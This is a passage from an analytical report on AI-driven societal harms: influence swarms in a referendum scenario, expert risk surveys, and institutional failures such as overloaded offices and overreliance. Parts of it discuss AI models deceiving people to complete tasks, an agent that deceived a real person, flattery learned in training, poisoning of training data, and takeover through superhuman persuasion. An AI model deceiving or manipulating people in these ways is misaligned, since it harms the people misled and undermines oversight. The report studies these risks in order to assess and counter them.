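| Accounts pass as residents | Trials in which local people try to pick out the chatbots | Volunteers know that they are looking for one |
| Groups accept the accounts | Accounts that platforms caught in earlier campaigns | The best fakes are missing from the sample |
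| Members misjudge local opinion | Surveys that ask people how their neighbours will vote | People misjudge this without any campaign |
| Some members change their vote | Persuasion experiments | Conditions differ from a real campaign |
| The result changes, or many people reject it | Past referendums and expert judgement | Nobody can rerun the vote without the campaign |

The evidence gets weaker from the top row to the bottom row, where the harm is. More generally, according to the framework, early signs become harder to detect and meaningful tests harder to run as a risk moves from the model out into society. Testing would be more useful if it focused on the question whose answer could change the overall assessment most, which may well be the one in the third row. If local groups hardly ever take newcomers seriously, the campaign stalls there, however good the model is. Spending the whole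 budget on the first two rows is tempting because those tests produce tidy numbers, but it would leave that question untested.

### Rating likelihood and severity

The evidence is too uneven to support a figure as precise as 3.7%, so the probabilistic framework uses wide bands, often a factor of ten across. Each band has written examples of what belongs in it, so that two assessors mean roughly the same thing by "severe". Experts supply the ratings for most diffuse harms, and two studies from 2026 show how researchers collect them. Both used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and members can reconsider their answers in later rounds.

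*AI swarms and democracy* (Gollwitzer, 2026) reports a study close to the referendum case, on coordinated networks of AI agents that keep lasting identities, adapt to people's replies and work across several platforms. First, 63 experts from eight fields proposed threats, countermeasures and opportunities, which produced 105 statements. Then 47 experts rated the statements, and 44 re-rated those on which the panel had not agreed. The panel judged 29 of the 41 threats likely within two years.

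The experts' ratings of likelihood were unrelated to their ratings of severity. They thought false political narratives were the most likely threat, and swayed elections the most severe but least likely. They expected swarms to erode the information environment rather than decide elections. They rated none of the 39 countermeasures as both effective and feasible. The countermeasures they thought most effective included making platforms legally liable and requiring users to prove they are real people. They considered these hard to introduce, more for political reasons than technical ones.

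This is a good reason to keep the three endings of the referendum scenario separate. The analysts might rate the changed result low on likelihood and high on severity, and the disputed result higher on likelihood and somewhat lower on severity. If they multiplied the two ratings, both endings could get the same score, although they call for different preparations. An electoral commission that fears a disputed result needs a plan for telling the public what it knows, but that plan would do little to stop votes from changing.

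The other study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is broader. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 people completed. It covered 24 risks, and the experts rated severity only for those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democratic norms or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts.

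The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if no new safeguards were added. With new safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The five most severe risks were dangerous capabilities (which include persuasion and manipulation), competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. Their order means little, because their average scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale.

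The choice of question mattered more. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, disinformation and influence ranked third, chosen by 22.1%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but only twentieth by severity. An institute that set its priorities by severity would probably drop overreliance, while one that set them by concern might well keep it, as AISI did for other reasons.

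Category names can mislead too. The panel in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of catastrophe from "false information" at 12.8%, but the study defines that category as systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently. A covert campaign like the one in the referendum scenario belongs under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which also includes automated censorship, so the study has no separate estimate for such campaigns.

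### What expert ratings can establish

A panel of experts can show what informed people believe and where they disagree, and their written reasons can reveal steps that an analyst has missed. This is enough to help an institute decide what to study first, but a panel can't show how often a harm will occur. Saeri and colleagues state that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

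They also give reasons to think the figures may be too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though they defined catastrophe far more strictly, with a threshold of 800 million deaths.

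The severity scale is also harder to apply to diffuse harms. An expert can picture a million deaths from a weapon, but it is harder to say how much damage to democratic norms would be equally severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find the levels easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social change, which could bias the comparison. Two experts who give the same rating may also have different pathways in mind. The referendum analysts could reduce this problem by showing their panel the written scenario and asking about one step at a time. An experienced moderator can estimate, for example, how likely a local group is to accept a fake resident for three months, and someone could later check that estimate.

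The two-year horizon of Gollwitzer's panel is an advantage because researchers can check at the end of 2028 which of the 29 threats appeared. The check will work better for some threats than others. False political narratives existed long before AI, so finding some in 2028 won't prove much unless researchers can tell who or what produced them.

### Choosing indicators

An indicator is something the analysts can observe that should change if a step in the pathway is taking place. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on the risks for African countries, propose indicators at three levels: the account, the network and the wider system. They treat the features of a swarm as matters of degree, so a campaign can be more or less swarm-like. The referendum analysts might choose one for each level:

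- Account: self-described residents who get simple local facts wrong, such as which day the market is held.
- Network: accounts with no visible connection that take up the same subject within hours of each other, on several platforms.
- System: a growing gap between how people say they will vote and how they think their neighbours will vote.

The third of these is probably the most valuable, because it concerns the harm and not the attacker's technique. A contractor can teach its chatbots about market day as soon as it learns that someone is checking, but it can't hide the gap without giving up the effect it wants. However, the gap could also widen for innocent reasons, such as one loud newspaper or a well-organised group of real residents. The analysts therefore need to start measuring it months before the accounts are likely to become active, to learn how large it usually is.

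They should also agree in advance on what each indicator will trigger. A suspicious network might lead to a private request to the platform, and a widening gap to a briefing for the electoral commission. Going public is riskier, because if the institute announces a foreign campaign and the accounts turn out to belong to a farmers' association, the institute itself will have raised a false alarm. Officials can reduce this risk by reporting what they have seen and how sure they are, without declaring that a swarm exists. The list should also include indicators of how well the country could cope with an exposed campaign, such as trust in the electoral commission.

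### Revising the model

In the probabilistic framework, analysts use the theoretical model to choose tests, then use the results to correct the model. The referendum analysts would do this on a schedule and whenever something important changed, such as the release of a much better open-weight AI model or a change in a platform's rules on new accounts.

Suppose a platform removes 600 fake accounts four months before the vote. Most had been members of local groups for weeks, but hardly anyone had replied to them. The analysts would now think it more likely that groups accept such accounts and less likely that the accounts influence anyone. They would also think a disputed result more likely, because the removal is public and either side can point to it. An analyst with a single overall risk score might have left it unchanged, since some of these revisions raise the risk and others lower it.

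The threat model is hardest to revise if the vote is over and nobody has found a campaign. There may have been none, or it may have been good enough to escape notice, and analysts who have spent a year on the threat will be inclined to believe the second. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand what they would expect to see if the threat were smaller than they thought. For example, they might expect the gap between real and perceived opinion to stay at its usual size until polling day. If it does, they should lower their ratings, even though a small campaign could still have gone unnoticed.

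## By what routes could AI manipulation cause large-scale harm?

The referendum campaign follows one route, in which outsiders misuse a model. Large-scale harm could also occur if the owner of a popular assistant covertly steers it, if a product learns to flatter its users without anyone intending it, or if a model manipulates people to finish a task or reach a goal of its own. The step at which the harm is most likely to stall differs for each route.

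### Outsiders misuse a model

AI manipulation can come from states, political parties, criminals, or firms that sell influence to any buyer. They must produce messages and get them to an audience before anyone's beliefs or actions can change.

Developers see the beginning of this pathway best. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that had used Claude models. Anthropic traced one to a French advertising agency. That operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 invented news sites, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. It rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. The operation drew few responses from real readers.

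Anthropic and OpenAI both grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from category one, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to category six. The French network was rated category two, and an operation that wrote Kenyan political tweets in batches of 50 was rated category one. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic reached category four, largely because it broadcast every day on a local radio station. Its operator used Claude to write scripts and employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Across all its cases, Anthropic found that operations had the widest genuine reach when state media broadcast their content.

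Manipulation campaigns are most likely to fail between publishing content and persuading people. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that generative AI can give foreign campaigns more and better material, but that it is still an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. An earlier campaign raised the same doubt. On Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and the research that Schroeder and colleagues cite detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

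The developers' reports may make this step look harder than it is. Developers often ban an operation while it is still preparing, and Anthropic can't follow an operation once it goes live. An operator who runs a downloaded model won't appear in a developer's records.

Two operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) got further. OpenAI put a Russian operation in Latin America in category five and an Iranian one in category four, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, though the articles often drew few comments. The Russian group ran a fake think tank and released a forged recording in which a water company employee said the Bolivian government was about to shut off La Paz's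 water. The government issued a denial.

Even a category five rating measures only reach. A denial shows that a rumour worried officials, but not how many people believed it. It is also unclear how much AI added. The think tank's Latin American staff wrote much of its published material themselves, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Operators in Russia had earlier used ChatGPT to promote another supposed group of experts, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copies of other people's work, according to its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that these actors typically combine AI with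 older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

AI swarms like the one in the referendum scenario might make persuasion easier. Under the definition in a 2026 *Science* paper by Schroeder and colleagues, a swarm's agents also vary their tone while pursuing shared goals, and need little human oversight. Schroeder and colleagues argue that what peers seem to think changes people's opinions more than evidence does. If so, a few hundred agents posing convincingly as neighbours could change opinions that thousands of unread articles didn't.

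Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways conditional because they depend on platforms that reward engagement and do little to check where messages come from, and because people may move to smaller groups or to news outlets they trust. But one pathway doesn't require persuading anyone. A swarm could harass a journalist or a candidate until they left public life.

Fraud and recruitment don't require mass persuasion either, because a few successes are enough. Anthropic describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, where about three quarters of the profiles were AI personas. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to keep talking after they used up a quota. The studio still had to hire real people for live video calls to prove its personas were human, though better video models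 may soon make them unnecessary. In another case, an operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach possible informants in Syria, where recruiting one well-placed person could have made the effort worthwhile. Claude provided live translation and advice on how to handle the conversations.

### An owner steers a popular assistant

Whoever controls a popular AI assistant could use it to manipulate the people who already bring it their questions, whereas a network of fake accounts has to find an audience first. The manipulator could be the company, an executive acting alone, or a government with power over the company. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that OpenAI and Claude could give enormous leverage to any power-seeker who controlled them.

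Suppose the company behind an assistant with 20 million users wants parliament to reject a competition law. It adds a hidden instruction to mention the law's drawbacks first and in more detail than its benefits. The assistant never lies, but if one user in 100 asks about the law, the slanted answers reach 200,000 people, some of whom are journalists, teachers or parliamentary staff who will pass the slant on.

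The closest case in Anthropic's report is its claim that two competitors, the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot presented the replies as the work of its own Kimi model and in one instance forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. According to Anthropic, the companies were collecting Claude's output to train their own models, and it doesn't accuse them of trying to change anyone's opinions. Still, if a company can replace the whole model without telling its customers, a changed instruction would be even harder for them to notice.

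Outsiders may also be able to steer an assistant by planting text in its training data. Schroeder and colleagues describe the "Pravda" network, which copies pro-Kremlin articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are mainly meant to be collected as training data for language models. A model trained on them could repeat their slant without its developer intending it.

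An owner's main difficulty is keeping the slant secret. It has to be strong enough to shift opinion but too faint to notice, and some employees will probably know about it. Outsiders can also question an assistant far more cheaply than they can poll the public. Suppose the assistant normally leads with the law's costs in 50% of its answers, and the instruction raises this to 55%. An auditor who collects about 800 answers has an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rise is only to 51%, the auditor needs about 20,000 answers, which is still affordable if the questioning is automated.

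That calculation requires the auditor to know what an unslanted answer looks like, and people who disagree about the law will also disagree about that. Comparing this month's answers with last month's avoids the dispute but misses a slant that was there from the start. The owner could also steer only some users, such as those in closely fought constituencies, and give everyone else a balanced answer. The company's records of how it instructed and trained the model would help most, but outsiders can rarely see them.

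### A product learns to please

An assistant can influence people without anyone planning it. Developers often train models partly on human ratings. A rater picks one of two replies, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the one chosen. If raters pick the flattering reply even slightly more often, the model can learn to flatter. A company strengthens this tendency when it keeps whichever version brings the most users back. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warned that systems may persuade people even if nobody designed them to, and that humanlike systems could become more persuasive as they form lasting relationships with users.

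In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) counts flattery as persuasion because the process that shaped the model favoured replies that influenced people, even though the model may not be trying to influence anyone.

The dating apps show how close this route can come to fraud. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion product, and nothing in the conversations revealed the deception or the payment scheme. Some users told their supposed match about a serious illness or acute distress, and the model stayed in character. An honest companion app, whose users know they are talking to a machine, could host many of the same conversations and earn more the longer they lasted.

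It is less clear how flattering individual users could harm a whole society. People have always had flattering friends, and a society can absorb many individual mistakes because they tend to cancel out, unless they have a common cause. Suppose 10,000 people each estimate the cost of a new hospital and are typically wrong by about £10 million. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be wrong by only about £100,000. If they all consult the same assistant and their errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the average will typically be wrong by about £3.2 million, and asking more people will barely reduce the error. Schroeder and colleagues worry that swarms will destroy the independence that makes crowds wise, but a single over-optimistic assistant could also do so.

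How much harm AI flattery does depends on whether users still talk to people who disagree with them. Users may also tire of praise, and a developer that checks its models for flattery can train them against it. Users' dependence on an AI is harder to undo. It also makes covert steering easier, because anyone who later buys the product gets users who already trust it.

### A model manipulates for its own ends

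A model can also manipulate people to finish a job. An agent that has to get a refund, for example, may find that an invented story works better than the truth. AISI has reported one incident, in August 2026, in which an AI agent deceived a real person. Such deceptions become a societal problem if very many agents commit them, or if a model uses them to pursue a long-term goal that people would otherwise block.

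Linch is most concerned about models persuasive enough to help bring about an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. The essay uses "persuasion" for many kinds of manipulation and social influence, including lies, selective truths and changing what people expect others to do, but not crude threats or bribes. A "superhuman" persuader would be clearly better than the best humans in several important respects, but would not need to be able to hypnotize people.

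The first of the argument's five premises is that today's models are well within the human range of persuasive ability. Linch places them between professionals and the best humans in laboratory settings, and between the average person and a professional in the real world. In the laboratory, they have beaten expert humans in trials such as those described in *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026). One objection is that the laboratory results mostly come from single text conversations, while a takeover would probably require long relationships, diplomacy or building a movement. Linch concedes that these results have so far had little effect on the real world, and that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI less eagerly than software engineers have.

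Linch's second premise is that models can become much more persuasive than the best humans and are reasonably likely to do so soon. A note to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* questions this because evolution probably rewarded persuasive humans much more than mathematical ones, so machines may have less room to improve on us in persuasion than in mathematics. The note makes this point tentatively, since language models already argue fairly well. Persuasion is also harder to train, because a computer can check a proof quickly but can't check whether a year of lobbying changed a minister's mind. On the other hand, a model could learn from millions of conversations at once, which no politician can do.

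The case for takeover depends most on the third premise, that many of the ways a takeover is most likely to happen first would require superhuman manipulation. A commenter under the forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* asks what catastrophic belief an AI could give people that human advisers wouldn't have given them anyway. The commenter also suspects that developers won't let models say whatever they want on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. The post partly answers this objection by arguing that people will have good reasons to trust a capable AI, unlike a salesman, and that the danger is that they won't notice when something it tells them is wrong. That is plausible, but it weakens Linch's premise as well as the objection, because a trusted adviser may not need superhuman persuasion to mislead people.

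After new evidence in late 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch added a note saying that superhuman persuasion is now somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. A model that already ran most of a laboratory's research might have less need to persuade people.

The fourth premise is that very persuasive AI could be catastrophic without a takeover. It could mislead people while they are making decisions about advanced AI, or lock in preferences they would have dropped after more thought. This premise is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require a model with goals of its own. It is also harder to test, since nobody knows what people would have preferred otherwise.

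Linch's fifth premise, which is also the conclusion, is that people should do significantly more to reduce and counteract these effects. That could be right even if the takeover premise is wrong, but it doesn't tell us how persuasion compares with other dangers. Linch ranks persuasion among the most important dangers, but now leans towards seeing a pause in AI development as the greater priority.

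A takeover by persuasion is most likely to fail at the step where particular people must be persuaded to do something catastrophic while other people and other AI systems can object. That step would be much more likely to succeed if decision-makers came to rely on one model, or on several that shared the same fault.

### Evidence for each route

| Route | Evidence that would raise concern | Evidence that would lower it |
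|---|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse a model | People who met a campaign changed their views more than similar people who didn't | Campaigns reach large audiences and have no measurable effect |
| An owner steers an assistant | Hidden instructions, or answers that keep moving towards the owner's interests | Audits from many kinds of account find no slant, and company records agree |
| A product learns to please | Over months, users become more dependent or start making the same mistakes | Users keep other sources of advice and judge as well as before |
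| A model manipulates for its own ends | Models deceive people without instructions to do so, and do it more when more is at stake | Models accept failure rather than deceive, even when they seem to be unobserved |

A comparison group is more useful than a count of posts for judging whether an outside campaign worked. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably from China, that claimed AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI calls the wider debate legitimate. If opposition to data centres grew afterwards, that alone wouldn't show that the posts had worked. Investigators would have to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't.

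An assistant's one-sided answer could come from an owner's instruction, a habit of pleasing users or a goal of the model's own. Testers can begin to tell these causes apart by varying one condition at a time, such as asking about the competition law first as a supporter and then as an opponent. If the answer follows the user's opinion, the model has probably learned to please users. If the answer gives the company's view both times, the testers should look for an instruction, though a slant in the training text could produce the same pattern. If the slant appears only when the model has a task that requires the user's agreement, such as collecting signatures against the law, the model may be manipulating people to complete the task.

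## How can AI weaken institutions without an attacker?

Thousands of people using AI for sensible reasons can together overload a public office, leave a hospital unable to cope without its software, or turn a dip in share prices into a crash. This can happen even when nobody means harm and every model works as its developer intended. A threat model for such a case has to explain how reasonable choices add up to a bad result, and why people keep making them.

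### Who is accountable?

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify societal-scale harms from AI by asking who was accountable for the technology and what they expected it to do. Their questions lead to six types:

- Diffusion of responsibility: no single group is accountable for the AI.
- Bigger than expected: the creators didn't expect a major effect on society.
- Worse than expected: they expected a major effect, but a good one.
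- Wilful indifference: they foresaw harm as a side effect and went ahead.
- Criminal weaponisation: criminals built the AI to hurt people.
- State weaponisation: a government did.

Critch and Russell's six categories cover every harm, but they point out that this alone proves little, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every harm too. Their classification is useful because it suggests where to intervene. For example, a criminal law may deter a criminal, but it does nothing about a harm that no one in particular caused.

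One fictional story shows how a careful developer can miss a harm. A chatbot that helps people with stress does well in a six-month trial, where users almost never regret talking to it. After its release, more than half of people in their twenties use it. It often tells them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, and because whole groups of friends hear the same advice, many leave their jobs or courses together. The trial couldn't have detected this group effect because it hadn't recruited groups of friends.

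A harm can also change type. The harm from the chatbot starts as "bigger than expected", but it becomes "wilful indifference" once the developer learns why users are resigning and doesn't change the chatbot.

### A flooded office

The planning office described earlier, which receives objections that residents write with chatbots, is a case of diffused responsibility. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure "congested bureaucracy". Writing a letter takes effort, which has kept the number of letters low enough for officials to read. A chatbot removes most of that effort, but the office may still have a legal duty to consider every submission.

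Suppose the office can handle 1,000 submissions a month and receives 800. Then residents start using chatbots, and submissions double to 1,600 a month. The backlog grows by 600 a month. After a year, 7,200 submissions are waiting, and a new one will wait about seven months.

If the number of submissions stayed at 800 but half of them took three times as long to handle, the office would have as much work as if it received 1,600 ordinary ones. By the end of the year, a new submission would again wait about seven months.

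Reports from Britain suggest that the length of AI-written complaints and requests may matter more than their number. *AI几分钟生成投诉信件，英国公共机构陷入“AI堵塞”核查困境* (Song, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Guardian* reporting, says that Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak. But an organisation of local government lawyers said that most complaints had grown to ten times their former length, and the longest known one ran to about 200 pages. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, AI-written requests often contain repetition, irrelevant remarks and invented information, which makes it hard to work out what the person wants. The GMB union, which represents MPs' staff, said that caseloads in some offices had at least doubled.

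Newport's council in Wales faces a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints, according to *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026). *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports a similar trend in Rhondda Cynon Taf. Much of this evidence comes from the people who have to answer these messages, and it doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as worse services.

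Some of the extra work also comes from the gain for democracy mentioned earlier, as TechRadar's headline *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* suggests. An office that treated all the extra submissions as spam would go back to hearing mainly from confident writers.

The office could use AI too. If a model summarises each submission and drafts a reply, staff might handle 2,000 a month.

| Situation | Received per month | Capacity per month | Backlog after a year | Wait for a new submission |
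|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 800 | 1,000 | None | Under a month |
| Residents use chatbots | 1,600 | 1,000 | 7,200 | About 7 months |
| The office uses AI too | 1,600 | 2,000 | None | Under a month |
| Quick replies attract more submissions | 2,400 | 2,000 | 4,800 | Over 2 months |

This assumes that the office adopts AI immediately. If it waits a year, it will need another 18 months to clear the backlog. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the situation in the last row to a congestion game, in which each person gains by sending more and everyone then waits longer.

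AI can also make mistakes that the table doesn't show. If the model misses the main point of 3% of submissions, the office will misunderstand 48 people a month. Overworked officials miss points too, so the model's error rate should be compared with theirs. But one model is likely to keep failing the same kinds of people, such as those who write in a second language or leave their real complaint to the last paragraph. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how distrust could grow when authorities automate welfare decisions. Citizens who distrust the system withdraw or resist. Officials take their criticism as a challenge to their authority and defend the system, which gives citizens more reason to distrust it.

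Some British bodies have responded by setting word limits or fixed forms, and Wiltshire Council is considering AI summaries of long emails. Wallace (2026) reports in *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints* that Ceredigion's council has changed its complaints policy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that such barriers do most harm to people with the fewest resources. A fee would be much worse than a word limit, which is probably the mildest of these barriers because a chatbot can shorten a letter as easily as it can lengthen one.

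### Six more failure modes

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues picture government as a loop: institutions take in what the public wants, process it, and report back in a form that people can challenge. A congested bureaucracy breaks the loop at the processing stage. They describe six other failures:

- Belief homogenisation: many people rely on a few similar models, and public debate loses some of its variety.
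- Belief reinforcement: assistants that remember their users keep agreeing with them, and people become less willing to change their minds.
- Epistemic flood: plausible content costs less to make than to check, so corrections come too late.
- Unauditable authority: an AI system makes so many decisions, for reasons so hard to verify, that nobody can hold the institution to account.
- Normative centralisation: a government that buys a model also gets its developer's values.
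- Power concentration: institutions come to need citizens less and AI suppliers more.

The first two can happen together, even though they may seem contradictory. For example, a town might consult residents on closing a library, and 300 of them might ask similar chatbots for help writing their letters. Both supporters and opponents of the closure become surer that they are right, yet almost all the letters discuss the same three subjects (cost, visitor numbers and online alternatives). Nobody mentions that the library is the only warm building where homeless people can spend a winter afternoon. Officials may also mistake 300 similar letters for 300 independent judgements.

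Developers have a commercial reason to make models more varied, because research customers want new ideas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect this pressure to be weak in government, law and everyday conversation, where people often prefer a safe answer. They also think uniformity is harder to correct in chatbots than in newspapers. When a newspaper slants a story, its rivals can say so in public, but a chatbot's answers are private.

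Dependence on private infrastructure gives suppliers power at several points. A country may need foreign chips, a foreign company's data centres and a foreign developer's model. A cut in the chip supply is obvious, but it is much harder to notice that a model's default advice on, say, family benefits reflects another country's assumptions. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, an earlier draft of the paper, called this dependence "rentership". A government can reduce it by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though it will still need chips, and someone will still have to choose the model's values.

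Better-behaved models would solve only some of these problems. Training a model to flatter less would make it reinforce users' beliefs less. But the planning office would still be flooded with letters even if every one were honest, polite and accurate, and testing the model's replies one at a time would not reveal the problem.

### From first use to failure in a critical service

Overreliance in critical services, one of the areas that AISI chose to study first, can develop in stages. A hospital's path might look like this:

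1. The hospital tries out software that suggests which patients can go home, and a nurse checks every suggestion.
2. The software is nearly always right, so nurses check less carefully.
3. The hospital stops training people to manage beds by hand, because it expects the software to keep improving.
4. Another 19 hospitals in the region buy the same system.
5. A faulty update stops the system in all 20 hospitals on the same morning, and few staff remember how to do the work without it.

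The third stage is an example of what *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls anticipatory disinvestment. People stop investing in a skill because they expect a machine to take it over, which makes that outcome more likely.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, notes that AI could make fewer errors than the people it replaces and still cause larger accidents, if a failure brings down a whole connected system. Suppose each of the 20 hospitals used to have one day a year when its own bed management broke down. The region lost 20 hospital-days a year, but two hospitals broke down on the same day only about once every two years. If the shared system fails for one day every two years, the region loses an average of only 10 hospital-days a year. But all 20 hospitals break down on the same day, so no neighbouring hospital can take the patients.

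The chain is easiest to break at the third stage, by having staff practise working without the software. This practice costs money every year and looks wasteful until the software fails, so a manager under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut it.

### Correlated decisions in finance

Automated trading has already produced a sudden failure that nobody planned. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell use the crash as an example of diffused responsibility.

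The trading algorithms involved in the 2010 market fall came from different companies. A similar fall could be worse if many funds used the same AI model. A fund might at first use AI only to summarise company reports, then to recommend trades. Eventually it might let the AI place the trades, because funds that wait for a person to approve each trade get worse prices.

Suppose ten funds own the same share. Each will sell if the price falls by a certain percentage, and each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. If their thresholds are spread out at 2%, 4%, 6% and so on, bad news that lowers the price by 2% makes one fund sell. The price is then down 3%, short of the next fund's 4% threshold, so the selling stops. If all ten funds use a model that sets the threshold at 2%, the same news makes them all sell and the price falls by 12%.

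Stock exchanges record every trade and can halt trading, so this failure is visible and sometimes reversible. A slower version would be harder to stop because there would be no equivalent of a trading halt. For example, if banks and insurers across a country relied on the same model to judge small businesses, they might all refuse the same firms within a few months.

### When harms combine

A society might survive each of these failures alone but not several together. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

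Kasirzadeh borrows the steps from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through the connections, grows as other parts react to it, and pushes the system past a tipping point. In an imagined 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, job losses and weak digital security have left people poor and distrustful. Then cyberattacks black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and governments can't organise a joint response because too few people believe what they are told.

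Bales gives a more specific reason why combined harms could be worse than the sum of their parts. The "polycrisis" model makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will make one another much worse, and the result will be a catastrophe. The second claim depends mainly on society's ability to respond, which AI could reduce in four ways:

- Broken social contract: unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which weakens the state.
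- Exhaustion: dealing with one harm uses up the people and money needed for another.
- Elite inaction: rich people can protect themselves, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Poor information: people can't agree on what is wrong or whom to believe.

Exhaustion is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a government has 100 crisis specialists, a wave of cyberattacks needs 70 of them, and a disinformation campaign needs 50. It could handle either one alone, but if both happen in the same month, it is 20 people short and can't prevent some of the damage it normally would.

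Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. Harms can also offset each other. Bales acknowledges, for example, that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that can happen without a crisis. They argue that economies, cultures and states broadly serve people for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, these systems need people's work, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of the second reason is easy to miss, because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people's work.

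AI could weaken institutions without an attacker by making them less dependent on people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages, and with them much of their influence as customers. Strikes would no longer stop production. A state that got most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture could also drift toward harmful ideas. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out, but AI systems could keep such ideas going.

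Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, since those that insist on human decisions lose business to those that don't. Governments could intervene, but companies that profit from automation can use some of their profits to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but lose influence. In the worst outcome, people can't afford basic necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

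Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues support the claim about taxes with research finding that states that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is one exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil, kept taxing its people, and has remained democratic. This suggests that a state can choose to keep depending on its citizens, though it may have to make that choice before the new money arrives.

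The change could begin long before AI replaces workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real AI use, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even though people still hold the jobs.

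### Are these models too broad to refute?

A story about slow decline can seem to fit any evidence. If the planning office copes, a believer can say the decline hasn't reached it yet, and if it struggles, that the decline has begun. The central term, "gradual disempowerment", is also vague, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says it still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

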